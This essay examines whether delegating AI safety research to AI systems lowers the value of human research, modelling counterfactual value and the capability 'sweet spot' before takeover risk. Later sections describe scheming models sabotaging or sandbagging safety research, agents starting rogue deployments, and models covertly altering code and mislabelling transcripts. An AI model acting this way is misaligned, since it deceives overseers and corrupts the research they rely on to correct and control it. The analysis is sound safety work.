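# Delegating AI safety research to AI systems without takeover risk, and the counterfactual value of human research

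## What is being delegated, and what counterfactual value means

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. Few people do this work. About 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025, according to Transformer's 2026 news feature *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* The companies that build the most advanced systems now expect AI to do a growing share of this research. That may make the research people do today less valuable, since AI systems might have done it later anyway. Whether it does depends first on what people hand over and on what "valuable" means.

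Alignment research is the largest part of the field. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend. The term describes a system's aims, not its ability or morals. An aligned system can fail because it lacks ability, as Transformer notes, and a system that runs a phishing campaign exactly as a scammer wishes is aligned with the scammer. Some people use the term more broadly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes "goal alignment", whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, from "value alignment", whether it holds to high-level principles and acts reasonably on them in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. Pachocki generally means value alignment when discussing why the research matters in the long term.

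*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In one example close to research, a system confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that withstand human overseers' scrutiny. Scheming is a more deliberate form of misalignment, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden goal. A scheming research system might sabotage its own experiments or withhold good ideas.

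Takeover risk is the chance that AI systems seize power from people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could lead to humanity's disempowerment or even extinction.

Capabilities research aims to improve what AI systems can do, whether or not it makes them safer. It overlaps with safety research. Pachocki's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. This was a step forward in alignment and also key to building the first AI assistants that people wanted to use.

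### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a piece of work is the value of the outcome with the work minus the value of the outcome without it:

counterfactual value = V(with the work) − V(without the work)

The "without" term should describe whatever would have happened otherwise. People easily make the mistake of comparing with nothing happening at all.

Suppose a caretaker clears snow off a shared path every morning at seven, and someone else shovels it at six. The shovelling is useful, since people walk on the path all day. But the caretaker would have cleared it at seven anyway, so the counterfactual value of the work is one extra hour of clear path, when hardly anyone is out.

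That value can still be large. A neighbour may have to leave for the hospital at half past six. Or the caretaker may be unreliable. Let H be the value of a clear path in the hour before seven, D its value for the rest of the day, and p the probability that the caretaker comes. With the early riser's work the outcome is worth H + D. Without it the expected value is pD. The difference is H + (1 − p)D. If the caretaker comes nine mornings in ten, the early riser gets credit for the hour and for a tenth of the day. (The sum leaves out whatever the caretaker does with a morning that has become free, which a full account would include.)

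In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, an advertisement for jobs on their team at Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Farquhar and Shah (2026) find it plausible that nobody else would have done much of the team's recent work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work. Their claim is about other researchers at the time. It does not address whether an AI system would have done the same work in 2028, which is the possibility that the case for a low counterfactual value rests on.

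### Who checks the work

Handing research to AI systems can mean delegation or deference, which are easy to confuse. In delegation, people give AI systems a research task but still choose the goals and check the results. In deference, people rely on AI systems for research and decisions that nobody checks any more.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* draws nearly the same line, and uses "hand-off" to mean that people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Carlsmith, now a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, stresses that AI systems could do alignment research better than any person while still working under human review. Review would not have to slow them down much, because people could read the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem.

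OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes delegation in practice. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. But with about three agent workdays for each human one, a person who tried to read everything the agents produced would have little time for anything else.

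Delegation can gradually become deference. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) models automated alignment as a sequence of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1, and their research produces a single estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. People hand over a larger share of the work with each round. The programme needs an Agent 0 that is not scheming. It also relies on the hope that, if each increase in capability is small, the current agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next one.

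This scheme doesn't specify the round at which delegation becomes deference. People might keep signing off on the final estimate long after they can no longer test what went into it. Pachocki's distinction also matters here, because goal alignment may be enough in a research assistant whose output people read and understand, but once nobody reads that output, much depends on the system's own values.

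### Three types of alignment work

"Alignment research" also covers tasks that differ a lot in how easily AI systems could automate them. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, November 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments that take a given idea of what alignment is as their starting point. A typical task is to find out which training methods raise a model's score on an existing alignment benchmark (a standard set of test questions or situations). Cotton-Barratt expects AI agents to be able to do such research in the not-too-distant future, because it requires much the same skills as automated capabilities research, which developers are pursuing anyway.

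Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. One example is deciding what a benchmark for deception should count as deception. Cotton-Barratt includes the design of metrics, benchmarks and evaluations in conceptual research, while granting that in current practice this design work is closely tied to experimental work and is often the hardest part of it. Separating the two is useful because it is easy to imagine AI systems automating all the rest of empirical research while people still choose the metrics. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

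Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned. For example, an AI system might audit the training data for a new model. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. In the most extreme form of direct work, a system that is already fairly well aligned and aims to become more so reflects on each change to itself, whereas ordinary training pushes towards a target without this reflection. This approach could use the system's full reasoning ability, but it is risky because people would need to be confident that the system started out close enough to the right values.

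A trial that Anthropic reported in August 2026 shows how the types of research fit together. Anthropic had its model Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and violations of privacy, in small models. For this empirical research, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained the models and tested them on public benchmarks, while a monitoring agent read each method before it ran. Anthropic then assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to fix failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, which is direct alignment work. The benchmarks came from human researchers, and in discussing its own results Anthropic raised the conceptual question of whether they measured the right things.

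Carlsmith draws a similar division but bases it on how people can check the research, separating work that experiments or formal proofs can settle from work that people can assess only by thinking about it. The two divisions agree on most cases. Under either one, the claim that AI will do the work later could be true of the experiments but false of the benchmark that makes them meaningful.

### How delegation became a mainstream plan

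In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the idea its usual name, a "minimal viable product" for alignment, in his personal newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, the phrase means the simplest version of a product that already does its job. In alignment, it means building one AI system that is aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research, then using it to help align its more capable successors, instead of trying to solve the problem for every future system.

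Carlsmith later set a higher bar for a minimal viable product, requiring it to safely perform every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. One reason to aim for this is that an aligned superintelligence would also meet the bar, so building the product can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. Another is that Carlsmith expects people to run out of time if AI labour accelerates capabilities research while safety research still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce.

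OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run at enormous scale. AXRP's *24* (2023), an episode of an interview podcast on AI risk, describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

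To align that first researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help people judge work that is hard to evaluate, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and test whether its methods detected them. The team said it needed these methods because existing alignment techniques depend on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

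The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, Transformer reports. The plan also changed. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote in January that the job is to build a model that can do alignment research, rather than to align superintelligence directly. The model must be as good at this research as the researchers themselves, and they must trust it more than themselves to do it well. That sounds close to deference, but Leike also expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, since alignment is their own field.

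Anthropic's institutional statements differ in how much delegation they describe. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes people delegating questions to AI researchers on a very large scale and calls human oversight essential. *When AI builds itself*, from June, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It adds that this trend, taken far enough, leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. The August report goes further, saying that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, Anthropic "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". The October 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 Anthropic's systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier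 research teams in fields that include AI. It also warns that such automation could outpace safety measures.

In 2023 OpenAI's stated target was a specialist in alignment. In September 2026 it described its aim as an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment, and reasoned that such a researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". One system would therefore do both capabilities and safety research. By its own measurements, the company had just reached an earlier milestone, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028. Pachocki ranks building this researcher, and iterating with it on alignment, as the most urgent of the company's three priorities. He also believes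 that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Google DeepMind has been less committed to the idea. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI might take on more safety tasks, because automated research could leave people very little calendar time to notice and fix problems. But their approach was "not primarily targeted" at building an AI system that does safety research, although developers could adapt it to do so. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company saw automated alignment research as a supporting tool and contrasted its own strategy with OpenAI's.

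The outline of that approach has hardly changed since, according to Farquhar and Shah, but automated research is now a major reason for the team's work. The team typically prepares for systems that have roughly human-level "raw intelligence" and dramatically accelerate progress through other advantages, such as speed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that the team used to avoid working on current versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. It has since reversed that policy, in part because near-future Gemini models might drive AI research directly and would need to be aligned before then.

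## The argument that research AI can do later is worth less now

Some people give low priority to research on s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They reason that doing this research today would change little, because aligned AI systems can do it later if alignment goes well, and people will have little hope of shaping the future if alignment goes badly.

Anthony DiGiovanni's short 2023 reply, *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, mentions several flaws in this reasoning but focuses on what it implies for alignment research. OpenAI, Anthropic and several leading figures in the field were already planning to delegate alignment work to AI, so if the prospect of delegation makes s-risk research less valuable, it should make alignment research less valuable too.

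People who leave s-risk research to aligned AI systems assume that alignment research has already succeeded. They can't assume this when leaving alignment research itself to AI, so the argument extends to alignment research only if some AI system is good enough to do that research, and safe enough to use, before it is finished.

DiGiovanni gives two claims that would make such a system likely, and describes them as plausible and apparently fairly common among alignment researchers. The first is that aligning models on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that AI companies would do it anyway to get useful work out of their models. The second is that purely predictive models of limited ability could help people with tasks they can't evaluate, which DiGiovanni considers the hardest part of alignment, and would pose very little takeover risk even if nobody had solved alignment for them.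 A purely predictive model forecasts something, such as what a competent researcher would write next, but does not act in pursuit of goals.

If both claims hold, much current alignment work will become obsolete, though not all of it because of AI. On tasks that people can evaluate, companies would do the work anyway for commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a likely example, since a company that wanted a product would have had good reason to develop something similar.

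The claim about predictive models matters less to current plans than it did in 2023, because the systems that now do research at OpenAI and Anthropic are agents. Even if purely predictive models are safe, the case that these agents are safe needs other support.

People could meet DiGiovanni's demand for consistency by discounting both alignment research and s-risk research, or neither. One commenter on the post already discounted the counterfactual value of alignment research "for exactly this reason". DiGiovanni would probably agree that alignment work is more likely to change the probability of misalignment than s-risk work is to change the probability of an s-risk, but thinks people overstate the gap. DiGiovanni also lists reasons for people to do some alignment research anyway, such as learning to recognise good work, and argues that several of them also apply to s-risk research. The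 post names easing the race between AI companies as one task that seems hard to delegate at all.

### Five premises

The post leaves much of the argument implicit. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

- Capability: AI systems will be able to do the research.
- Safety: these systems will pose little takeover risk, even if people have not done that research first.
- Reliability: their work will be right, or someone will catch the errors.
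- Use: whoever controls the systems will put them to this work in time.
- Substitution: human work done now adds little to what the systems will produce.

If all five are true of some piece of research, then doing it now has little counterfactual value.

Capability rules out the possibility that AI systems will be unable to do some necessary part of the research, most likely a conceptual part, until it is too late. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* accepts that present work on practical alignment methods may not matter much if automated research later becomes far faster, but it makes an exception for creating benchmarks, because good ones seem to require deep understanding and philosophical thought.

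The premise may therefore hold in some fields but not others. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated* compares fields by how easily people can verify the results and how much incentive the leading companies have to automate the work. A field with quick, clear feedback and commercial uses would be automated early. Research on bargaining between AI systems would probably be automated later, since it has little of either. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems, reports in its agenda that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about one such topic, even with substantial context. But it finds them helpful for some conceptual tasks and thinks the number of such tasks might soon grow quickly.

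The safety premise needs its second half, "even if people have not done that research first". Without it, an AI researcher could satisfy the premise even if its safety depended on the work that people would skip if they accepted the argument. The premise also excludes AI systems that become dangerous before they become useful for alignment. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* considers serious danger from the first automated researchers unlikely. If they were misaligned, they might try to deceive their evaluators, get caught fairly easily and prove useless. But the same post raises a harder possibility, that finding a way to align a system of capability *n* takes a system of capability *n* + 1. In that case, the help would always have to come from a system that nobody yet knows how to align.

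A system that gets caught and discarded satisfies the safety premise but not the reliability premise, and so does a harmless, well-meaning system that does bad research. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives an example from human research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers could explain perhaps 40–60% of some behaviour, by a standard measure, and get interesting-looking results, but what they cared about may have been in the last 1%. Nobody had sabotaged anything, and the results weren't wrong. The field changed course partly because other researchers objected. If AI systems produced such work many times faster and the number of capable critics stayed the same, the objections might come too late.

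AI systems can make errors and still satisfy the reliability premise, as long as a person or another AI system catches the errors that matter. If an AI system does the checking, its judgement needs the same scrutiny.

The use premise is that companies and governments will put safe, competent AI researchers to work on safety, rather than have them spend nearly all their time making AI more capable. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that AI companies already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and predicts that they will do the same with AI researchers. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at the evaluation organisation METR, was fairly optimistic about using early AI systems to manage the risks of later ones. But the window for doing so might last a year or less, and the companies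 had made no quantitative commitments about how much AI labour they would redirect to safety in that time.

The words "in time" matter here. A company could intend to devote half its AI labour to safety and still begin too late.

Substitution is about how human and AI research interact. If AI systems one day produce excellent safety research partly because people spent years building good benchmarks and posing good questions, then capability, safety, reliability and use would all hold, but the human work would still have made a large difference. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* describes one way this might happen. People could give later AI systems a research agenda to pursue, even a hopelessly incomplete one. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the systems' judgement about what to study.

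If a premise of this argument is false, the effect on the value of human research depends on why it is false. If AI systems can't do conceptual work, human conceptual work matters more. But if companies don't use AI systems for safety research because they care little about safety, they may also ignore what human researchers find. In that case, changing the companies' incentives could be worth more than another technical result.

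### How large the discount is

A simple model shows how much these premises matter. Suppose solving one safety problem is worth V. People working on it now solve it with probability h, and AI systems working on it later solve it with probability a, whether or not people have tried. A solution from either is enough to gain V.

If people do nothing, the expected value is aV. If they do the work, the problem remains unsolved only when both attempts fail, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − a) if the attempts are independent. The counterfactual value of the human work is the difference:

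[1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)]V − aV = h(1 − a)V

The formula counts only the cases in which people succeed and AI would have failed. This is like the snowy path example, with AI as the caretaker, except that the early riser was certain to clear the snow, while h, the chance that people succeed, is usually well below 1.

Suppose h is 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. If AI systems have no chance of solving the problem (a = 0), human work is worth 0.2V. If they have an 80% chance (a = 0.8), it is worth 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) × V, or 0.04V, which is four fifths less. The reduction would be four fifths for any other h too, because the fraction of value lost equals a.

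Capability, safety, reliability and use together determine a, since AI systems solve the problem only if all four hold. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, then a is 0.9 to the fourth power, about 0.66, and human work is worth about 0.07V. Reaching a = 0.8 takes about 95% for each premise. At 70% each, a falls to about 0.24, and human work keeps three quarters of its value. Someone can think every premise more likely than not and still have little reason to discount human research. (These are conditional probabilities, so they may be higher than they first appear. A world in which AI systems are safe and reliable is probably also one in which companies are readier to use them.)

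People who have thought about delegation disagree widely about the value of a. A commenter on *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gave a probability of about 0.93 that people will hand over enough to justify research on how to do it, but only about 0.14 that the handover will be sufficient for a good future without people solving what the commenter considers the obvious alignment problems. The second estimate roughly corresponds to a, though it covers the whole future and not a single problem. With a = 0.14 and h = 0.2, human work is worth about 0.17V, more than four times as much as with a = 0.8. Someone could therefore be nearly certain of large-scale delegation and still discount human research very little.

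The model also illustrates DiGiovanni's point about consistency. Suppose that a is 0.9 for s-risk research and 0.8 for alignment research, and that h and V are the same for both (a large simplification). Then s-risk research is worth 0.02V and alignment research 0.04V, twice as much. Someone who applies the discount only to s-risk research would compare 0.02V with 0.2V and conclude that alignment research is worth ten times as much. Alignment research is worth more in both calculations, but most of the tenfold difference comes from not applying the discount to it.

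Substitution enters the model as the assumption that a stays the same whatever people do now. If human work instead raises the AI systems' chance of success from a₀ to a₁, its value becomes:

h(1 − a₁)V + (a₁ − a₀)V

With h = 0.2, human work that also raises a from 0.8 to 0.85 is worth 0.08V instead of 0.04V, and 0.05V of that comes from helping the AI systems succeed. So when a is already high, a researcher may do more good by slightly improving the later AI research than by trying to solve the problem first.

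None of these discounts reduces the value to zero, which would require that a = 1 or that people succeed only where AI would have succeeded anyway. If V is the value of preventing a catastrophe, 0.04V may still be very large. But the discount can change whether a person should choose this research over other work. Someone who could do other work worth 0.05V should prefer it to research worth 0.04V, but not to research worth 0.2V. For an individual researcher, h is only the amount by which that person raises the chance of success, so the value is much smaller than the whole field's, but the factor (1 − a) is the same.

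### When people and AI fail together

The model's least realistic assumption is that human and AI success are independent. If AI systems fail because a problem is too hard, people have probably failed as well, so human work is worth less than h(1 − a)V.

The illustration below keeps the overall chances at 0.2 for people and 0.8 for AI. It assumes the problem is easy with probability 0.8 and hard with probability 0.2. In each case, the two attempts are independent.

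| | If the problem is easy | If it is hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People succeed | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| AI succeeds | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| People succeed and AI fails | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

Human work is now worth 0.016V, less than half of the 0.04V that the simple formula gives. It is worth nothing in the extreme case where neither people nor AI can solve the hard version and AI always solves the easy one.

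The error can also make human work seem less valuable than it is. If AI systems fail because progress in AI has stalled, people would have more years to work, and their chance of success might be 0.5, compared with 0.125 in the worlds where AI succeeds. The overall chances of success are still 0.2 for people and 0.8 for AI, but human work is worth 0.1V. With the same overall chances, its value could be anywhere from zero to 0.2V, the value with no discount. It depends on how often people succeed when AI fails, and therefore on why AI fails. A blind spot shared by people and AI lowers the value of human work, but a fault specific to AI systems, such as deliberate sabotage of their own research, need not.

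The model also assumes that people can recognise a failure. If AI systems produce a convincing but mistaken solution, a company may deploy a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. The AI research is then worse than no research, and a correct human solution helps only if the company prefers it to the mistaken one. But human work that exposes the mistake would be worth more than the formula implies.

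### Time saved

Some research is valuable because it produces a solution sooner, even when AI systems would certainly have found it later. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* considers a future in which automated research makes a year's worth of today's alignment progress in a day. At that speed, a year of work now saves one day later. More generally, if automated research is k times as fast as today's, m years of progress at today's pace save m/k years.

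A day might matter a great deal during crunch time, the short period in which AI systems can do most research but are not yet beyond human oversight. If that period lasts a year, and each year of present progress saves one day of it, ten years of progress would save ten days, or just under 3% of the period. That is a small gain, though perhaps not negligible if the research would otherwise finish slightly too late.

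The calculation assumes that AI speeds up every part of the research equally. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* distinguishes work that many agents can do in parallel from work in which one central problem holds up everything after it. A company can run a thousand separate experiments by starting more agents, but it can't split up a theoretical problem that nobody understands well enough to divide. If automation makes such work only ten times faster, a year of progress now saves more than five weeks of later work. Research can also do good in the meantime, since a method that makes today's models safer helps the people who use them now, even if an AI system would have discovered it in 2028.

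A researcher who accepts the discount might therefore keep the same subject but work on different questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk now plans its research partly in this way. It is studying how early decisions about AI could close off ways for AI systems to avoid costly conflict. It intends to leave to future AI assistants other open questions that seem important but less urgent or harder to make progress on. It is also building a benchmark to find out which of these tasks it can trust an AI system to do from start to finish, and at which points in the others the system should check in with a person.

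## What it means for an AI system to pose no takeover risk

The argument for leaving research to AI depends on a single system that can do the research and that people can use without much risk of takeover. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The chatbots of 2023 were too weak to seize power or to solve alignment. A superintelligence could presumably do the research, but nobody would know whether to trust it. Evidence that a system meets one requirement can therefore count against its meeting the other.

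In practice, people use "no takeover risk" to mean that the risk is small enough to accept in return for the research, because hardly any capable system could meet the standard taken literally.

### Three grounds for calling a system safe

People have three main grounds for thinking that an AI system will not take over: it is unable to, it doesn't want to, or it is not an agent, meaning that it does not choose actions in pursuit of goals. Similarly, a bank can leave a clerk alone beside the vault because the clerk doesn't know the combination or is honest, and it can leave a cash-counting machine there because the machine has no goals.

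Whether an AI system is unable to take over depends on its surroundings as well as its skills. The same model might have no workable way to gain power inside one company's computers but several inside another's, where it has more access and fewer people are watching. Inability also becomes a weaker basis for ruling out takeover risk as models improve and become more useful for research.

A system with no wish to take over would pose no takeover risk even if it could succeed. But people have to infer its motives from its behaviour, training and internal workings, and a scheming system has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Motives matter much less if a system is not an agent, but this no longer applies once somebody makes the system part of an agent.

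The reason an AI system poses no takeover risk matters for the value of human research, because the premise that the system is safe has to hold even if people have not done the alignment research first. A system that is unable to take over, or that is not an agent, could in principle satisfy this premise without much alignment work. Getting a system not to want to take over is itself an alignment result, so anyone who relies on it has to explain how it was achieved. Perhaps companies would achieve it with little extra effort while making useful products, as DiGiovanni's first claim suggests. Otherwise it comes from the same research that the argument was supposed to make less valuable.

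### Systems that are not agents

DiGiovanni's second claim concerned purely predictive models. The best-known proposal for a safe system of this general kind is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both include estimates of uncertainty.

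The method is Bayesian: each theory gets a weight according to how probable it is given the data, and an answer averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a researcher asks whether a new training method will reduce deception in a model. One theory, weighted 0.7, gives the method a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory, weighted 0.3, gives it 20%. The system should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, and be able to explain where the theories disagree. It has no stake in the answer and takes no action based on it.

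Bengio and colleagues see three uses for such a system. It could help human scientists, including AI safety researchers. It could act as a guardrail on AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a limit people have set. And it could help people build superintelligent AI more safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

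Scientist AI, the design proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to explain human behaviour without copying it. By contrast, a model that predicts what a competent researcher would write next imitates people, who sometimes deceive others and protect themselves. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a model could pick up these traits and still become more capable than any person, partly because many copies of it can run at once. If they are right, the safety of a "purely predictive" model also depends on what it learns to predict.

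They also accept that goals might emerge in a system that nobody designed to have any. To make this less likely, they would fix the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's effects on the world, and ask some questions about hypothetical situations, so that the system cannot gain by influencing what it predicts. They would also avoid persistent loops that feed the system's outputs back into it. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

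The main objection is that a system able to carry out a long research project is an agent, whatever its designers call it. Over several weeks, something has to make thousands of small decisions, such as which experiment to run next, whether a strange result is a bug, and when to give up on an approach. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs without reinforcement learning, for instance by finding the experiment for which rival theories' predictions differ most. That may well work for one experiment. But if a person then approves and runs each one, the research moves at about that person's speed. If a program instead runs each experiment and feeds the result back to get the next, the combined system pursues a goal over a long period, even though the predictor inside it has no goal, and it contains the kind of loop the design was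 supposed to avoid.

This combination might still be safer than an ordinary agent, since its goal is written down and people can inspect each step. A good predictor could also save human researchers a lot of time by showing which experiments aren't worth running. But it would only assist those researchers, which is a weaker reason to think that today's research will become redundant. For the agents that companies actually use, the safety premise depends on the other two grounds.

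### The sweet spot

An AI system could be good enough at research to help greatly and still be too weak to take over. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls this range of ability the "sweet spot". AI systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem, if people can get them to use that capability. But given the measures people have taken against takeover, no attempt by these systems to disempower humanity would have more than a trivial chance of success.

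In what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", beyond the sweet spot, AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. Delegation can continue there only if people have learned enough about shaping the systems' motives. A company that leaves the sweet spot stops relying on the systems being unable to take over and starts relying on their having no wish to. The hope is that AI systems will have done enough alignment research by then to justify this change.

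A sweet spot could exist because research and takeover require different abilities. The best human alignment researchers can't take over the world, and their skills alone wouldn't enable an AI system to do so. Companies can widen the sweet spot by limiting what their systems can access, and AI systems can help, for example by improving cybersecurity. There may be several sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests that AI might become useful for helping people coordinate before it becomes useful for alignment research. By the same reasoning, if conceptual research requires more capable systems than empirical research, the sweet spot for empirical research may open earlier.

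Some people think there is no sweet spot, and that AI systems will be unhelpful, unsafe or both until people make radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that iterative alignment has an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, went further and held that people should make themselves smarter before attempting the technical problem. If either view is right, the safety premise fails. Human alignment research then keeps its value, or, on the institute's view, has little value until people are smarter. Carlsmith doesn't rule out such views, and notes that AI systems might be able to disempower people before they can help much. But he thinks it would be foolish to give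 up on AI labour now, before anyone has made a serious effort to use it.

The skills needed for safety research and for takeover overlap more than the comparison with human experts implies. An AI system that does this research needs to write software, run long projects and understand how companies train models, and all of these skills would help it evade human control if it wanted to. It also works near the computers on which a company trains its next model.

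The comparison with one expert misleads in another way, because companies run many copies of a model at once. The danger depends on what the copies could do together, and Carlsmith counts people as more vulnerable when fewer systems, with less coordination, could succeed. Copies of one model also tend to share its faults. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. It should expect about ten corrupt employees among 990 honest ones, some of whom would notice. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being a schemer, then 99 times in 100 it has no schemers, and the other time it has 1,000. The expected number is ten in both cases, but only the copies could all be corrupt together. (A model that schemes only in certain situations would fall somewhere in between.)

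This makes the sweet spot narrower than it would appear from testing one copy. Much of the benefit of delegation comes from running thousands of AI researchers, but adding more also increases what they could do if they were all misaligned. A company that is inside the sweet spot with a hundred copies of a model could leave it by running a million.

The limited evidence available suggests that AI systems in early 2026 were still too weak to take over. In February and March, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking at "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission or oversight. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary and so a weak source, METR found that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. That is well short of the ability to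 disempower humanity, though it suggests that the gap was no longer enormous.

It is less clear whether systems are already useful enough. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. In September, Anthropic judged in their *System Card* (2026) that the model was well below its human researchers and engineers in ability. "Radically improve" is a vague standard, but a model like that probably doesn't meet it for the hardest parts of alignment research. Present systems may be near the beginning of a sweet spot, if there is one.

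AI systems may not stay in the sweet spot for long. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. If crossing the sweet spot would have taken a year at the old pace, it would take six months at twice that pace, and between about four and nine months across METR's range. It would take less time if progress keeps accelerating. AI systems may speed up safety research as well, but some of that research has to wait for people to read and think about the results.

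Companies could stay in the sweet spot longer by slowing down. Carlsmith argues that a pause inside the sweet spot is more useful than an earlier pause of the same length, because people can use it for AI-assisted research. But he also gives reasons to doubt a plan to race to the edge and then slow down. Companies will have built up momentum by then, whereas earlier restraint might have given them practice in coordinating. They may also find it hard to tell when they are in the sweet spot. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the limit of what a company can safely use differs between companies, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. It therefore doesn't help much for a careful company to be in its sweet spot if a careless competitor has already left its own.

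### Harmless systems that ruin the research

A system that cannot take over may still ruin the research that people give it, deliberately or by mistake. It might deliberately sabotage an experiment or "sandbag", which means doing worse than it is able to. This takes much less ability than a takeover, because the system only has to make some results wrong or hold back good ideas, without defeating anyone or holding on to power. A schemer too weak to take over might do this so that a later model could. Carlsmith is particularly concerned that power-seeking systems would spoil safety research, the field that matters most, while doing capabilities research properly, so that progress looked normal in every other field.

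In simulated workplaces, AI agents have already interfered with work without trying to seize power. In case studies published on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe frontier models that covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were contrived, so they don't show how often models would do this in real research. But safety researchers use AI systems to label large numbers of transcripts, so a model that mislabels them could distort a study without changing the experiment itself.

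An AI system may make an honest error, such as misunderstanding a statistical method, without any bad motive. It may also damage the research as a side effect of pursuing something else. For example, it might corrupt shared training data while taking a shortcut on an unrelated task. This falls between honest error and deliberate sabotage, because the system didn't intend to harm the research but also didn't misunderstand its instructions.

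The table shows which failures remain possible if each ground for safety really holds.

| If the system is... | Takeover | Deliberate spoiling | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| unable to take over | No | Yes | Yes |
| without any wish to take over | No | Yes, from other motives | Yes |
| not an agent | No | No | Yes |

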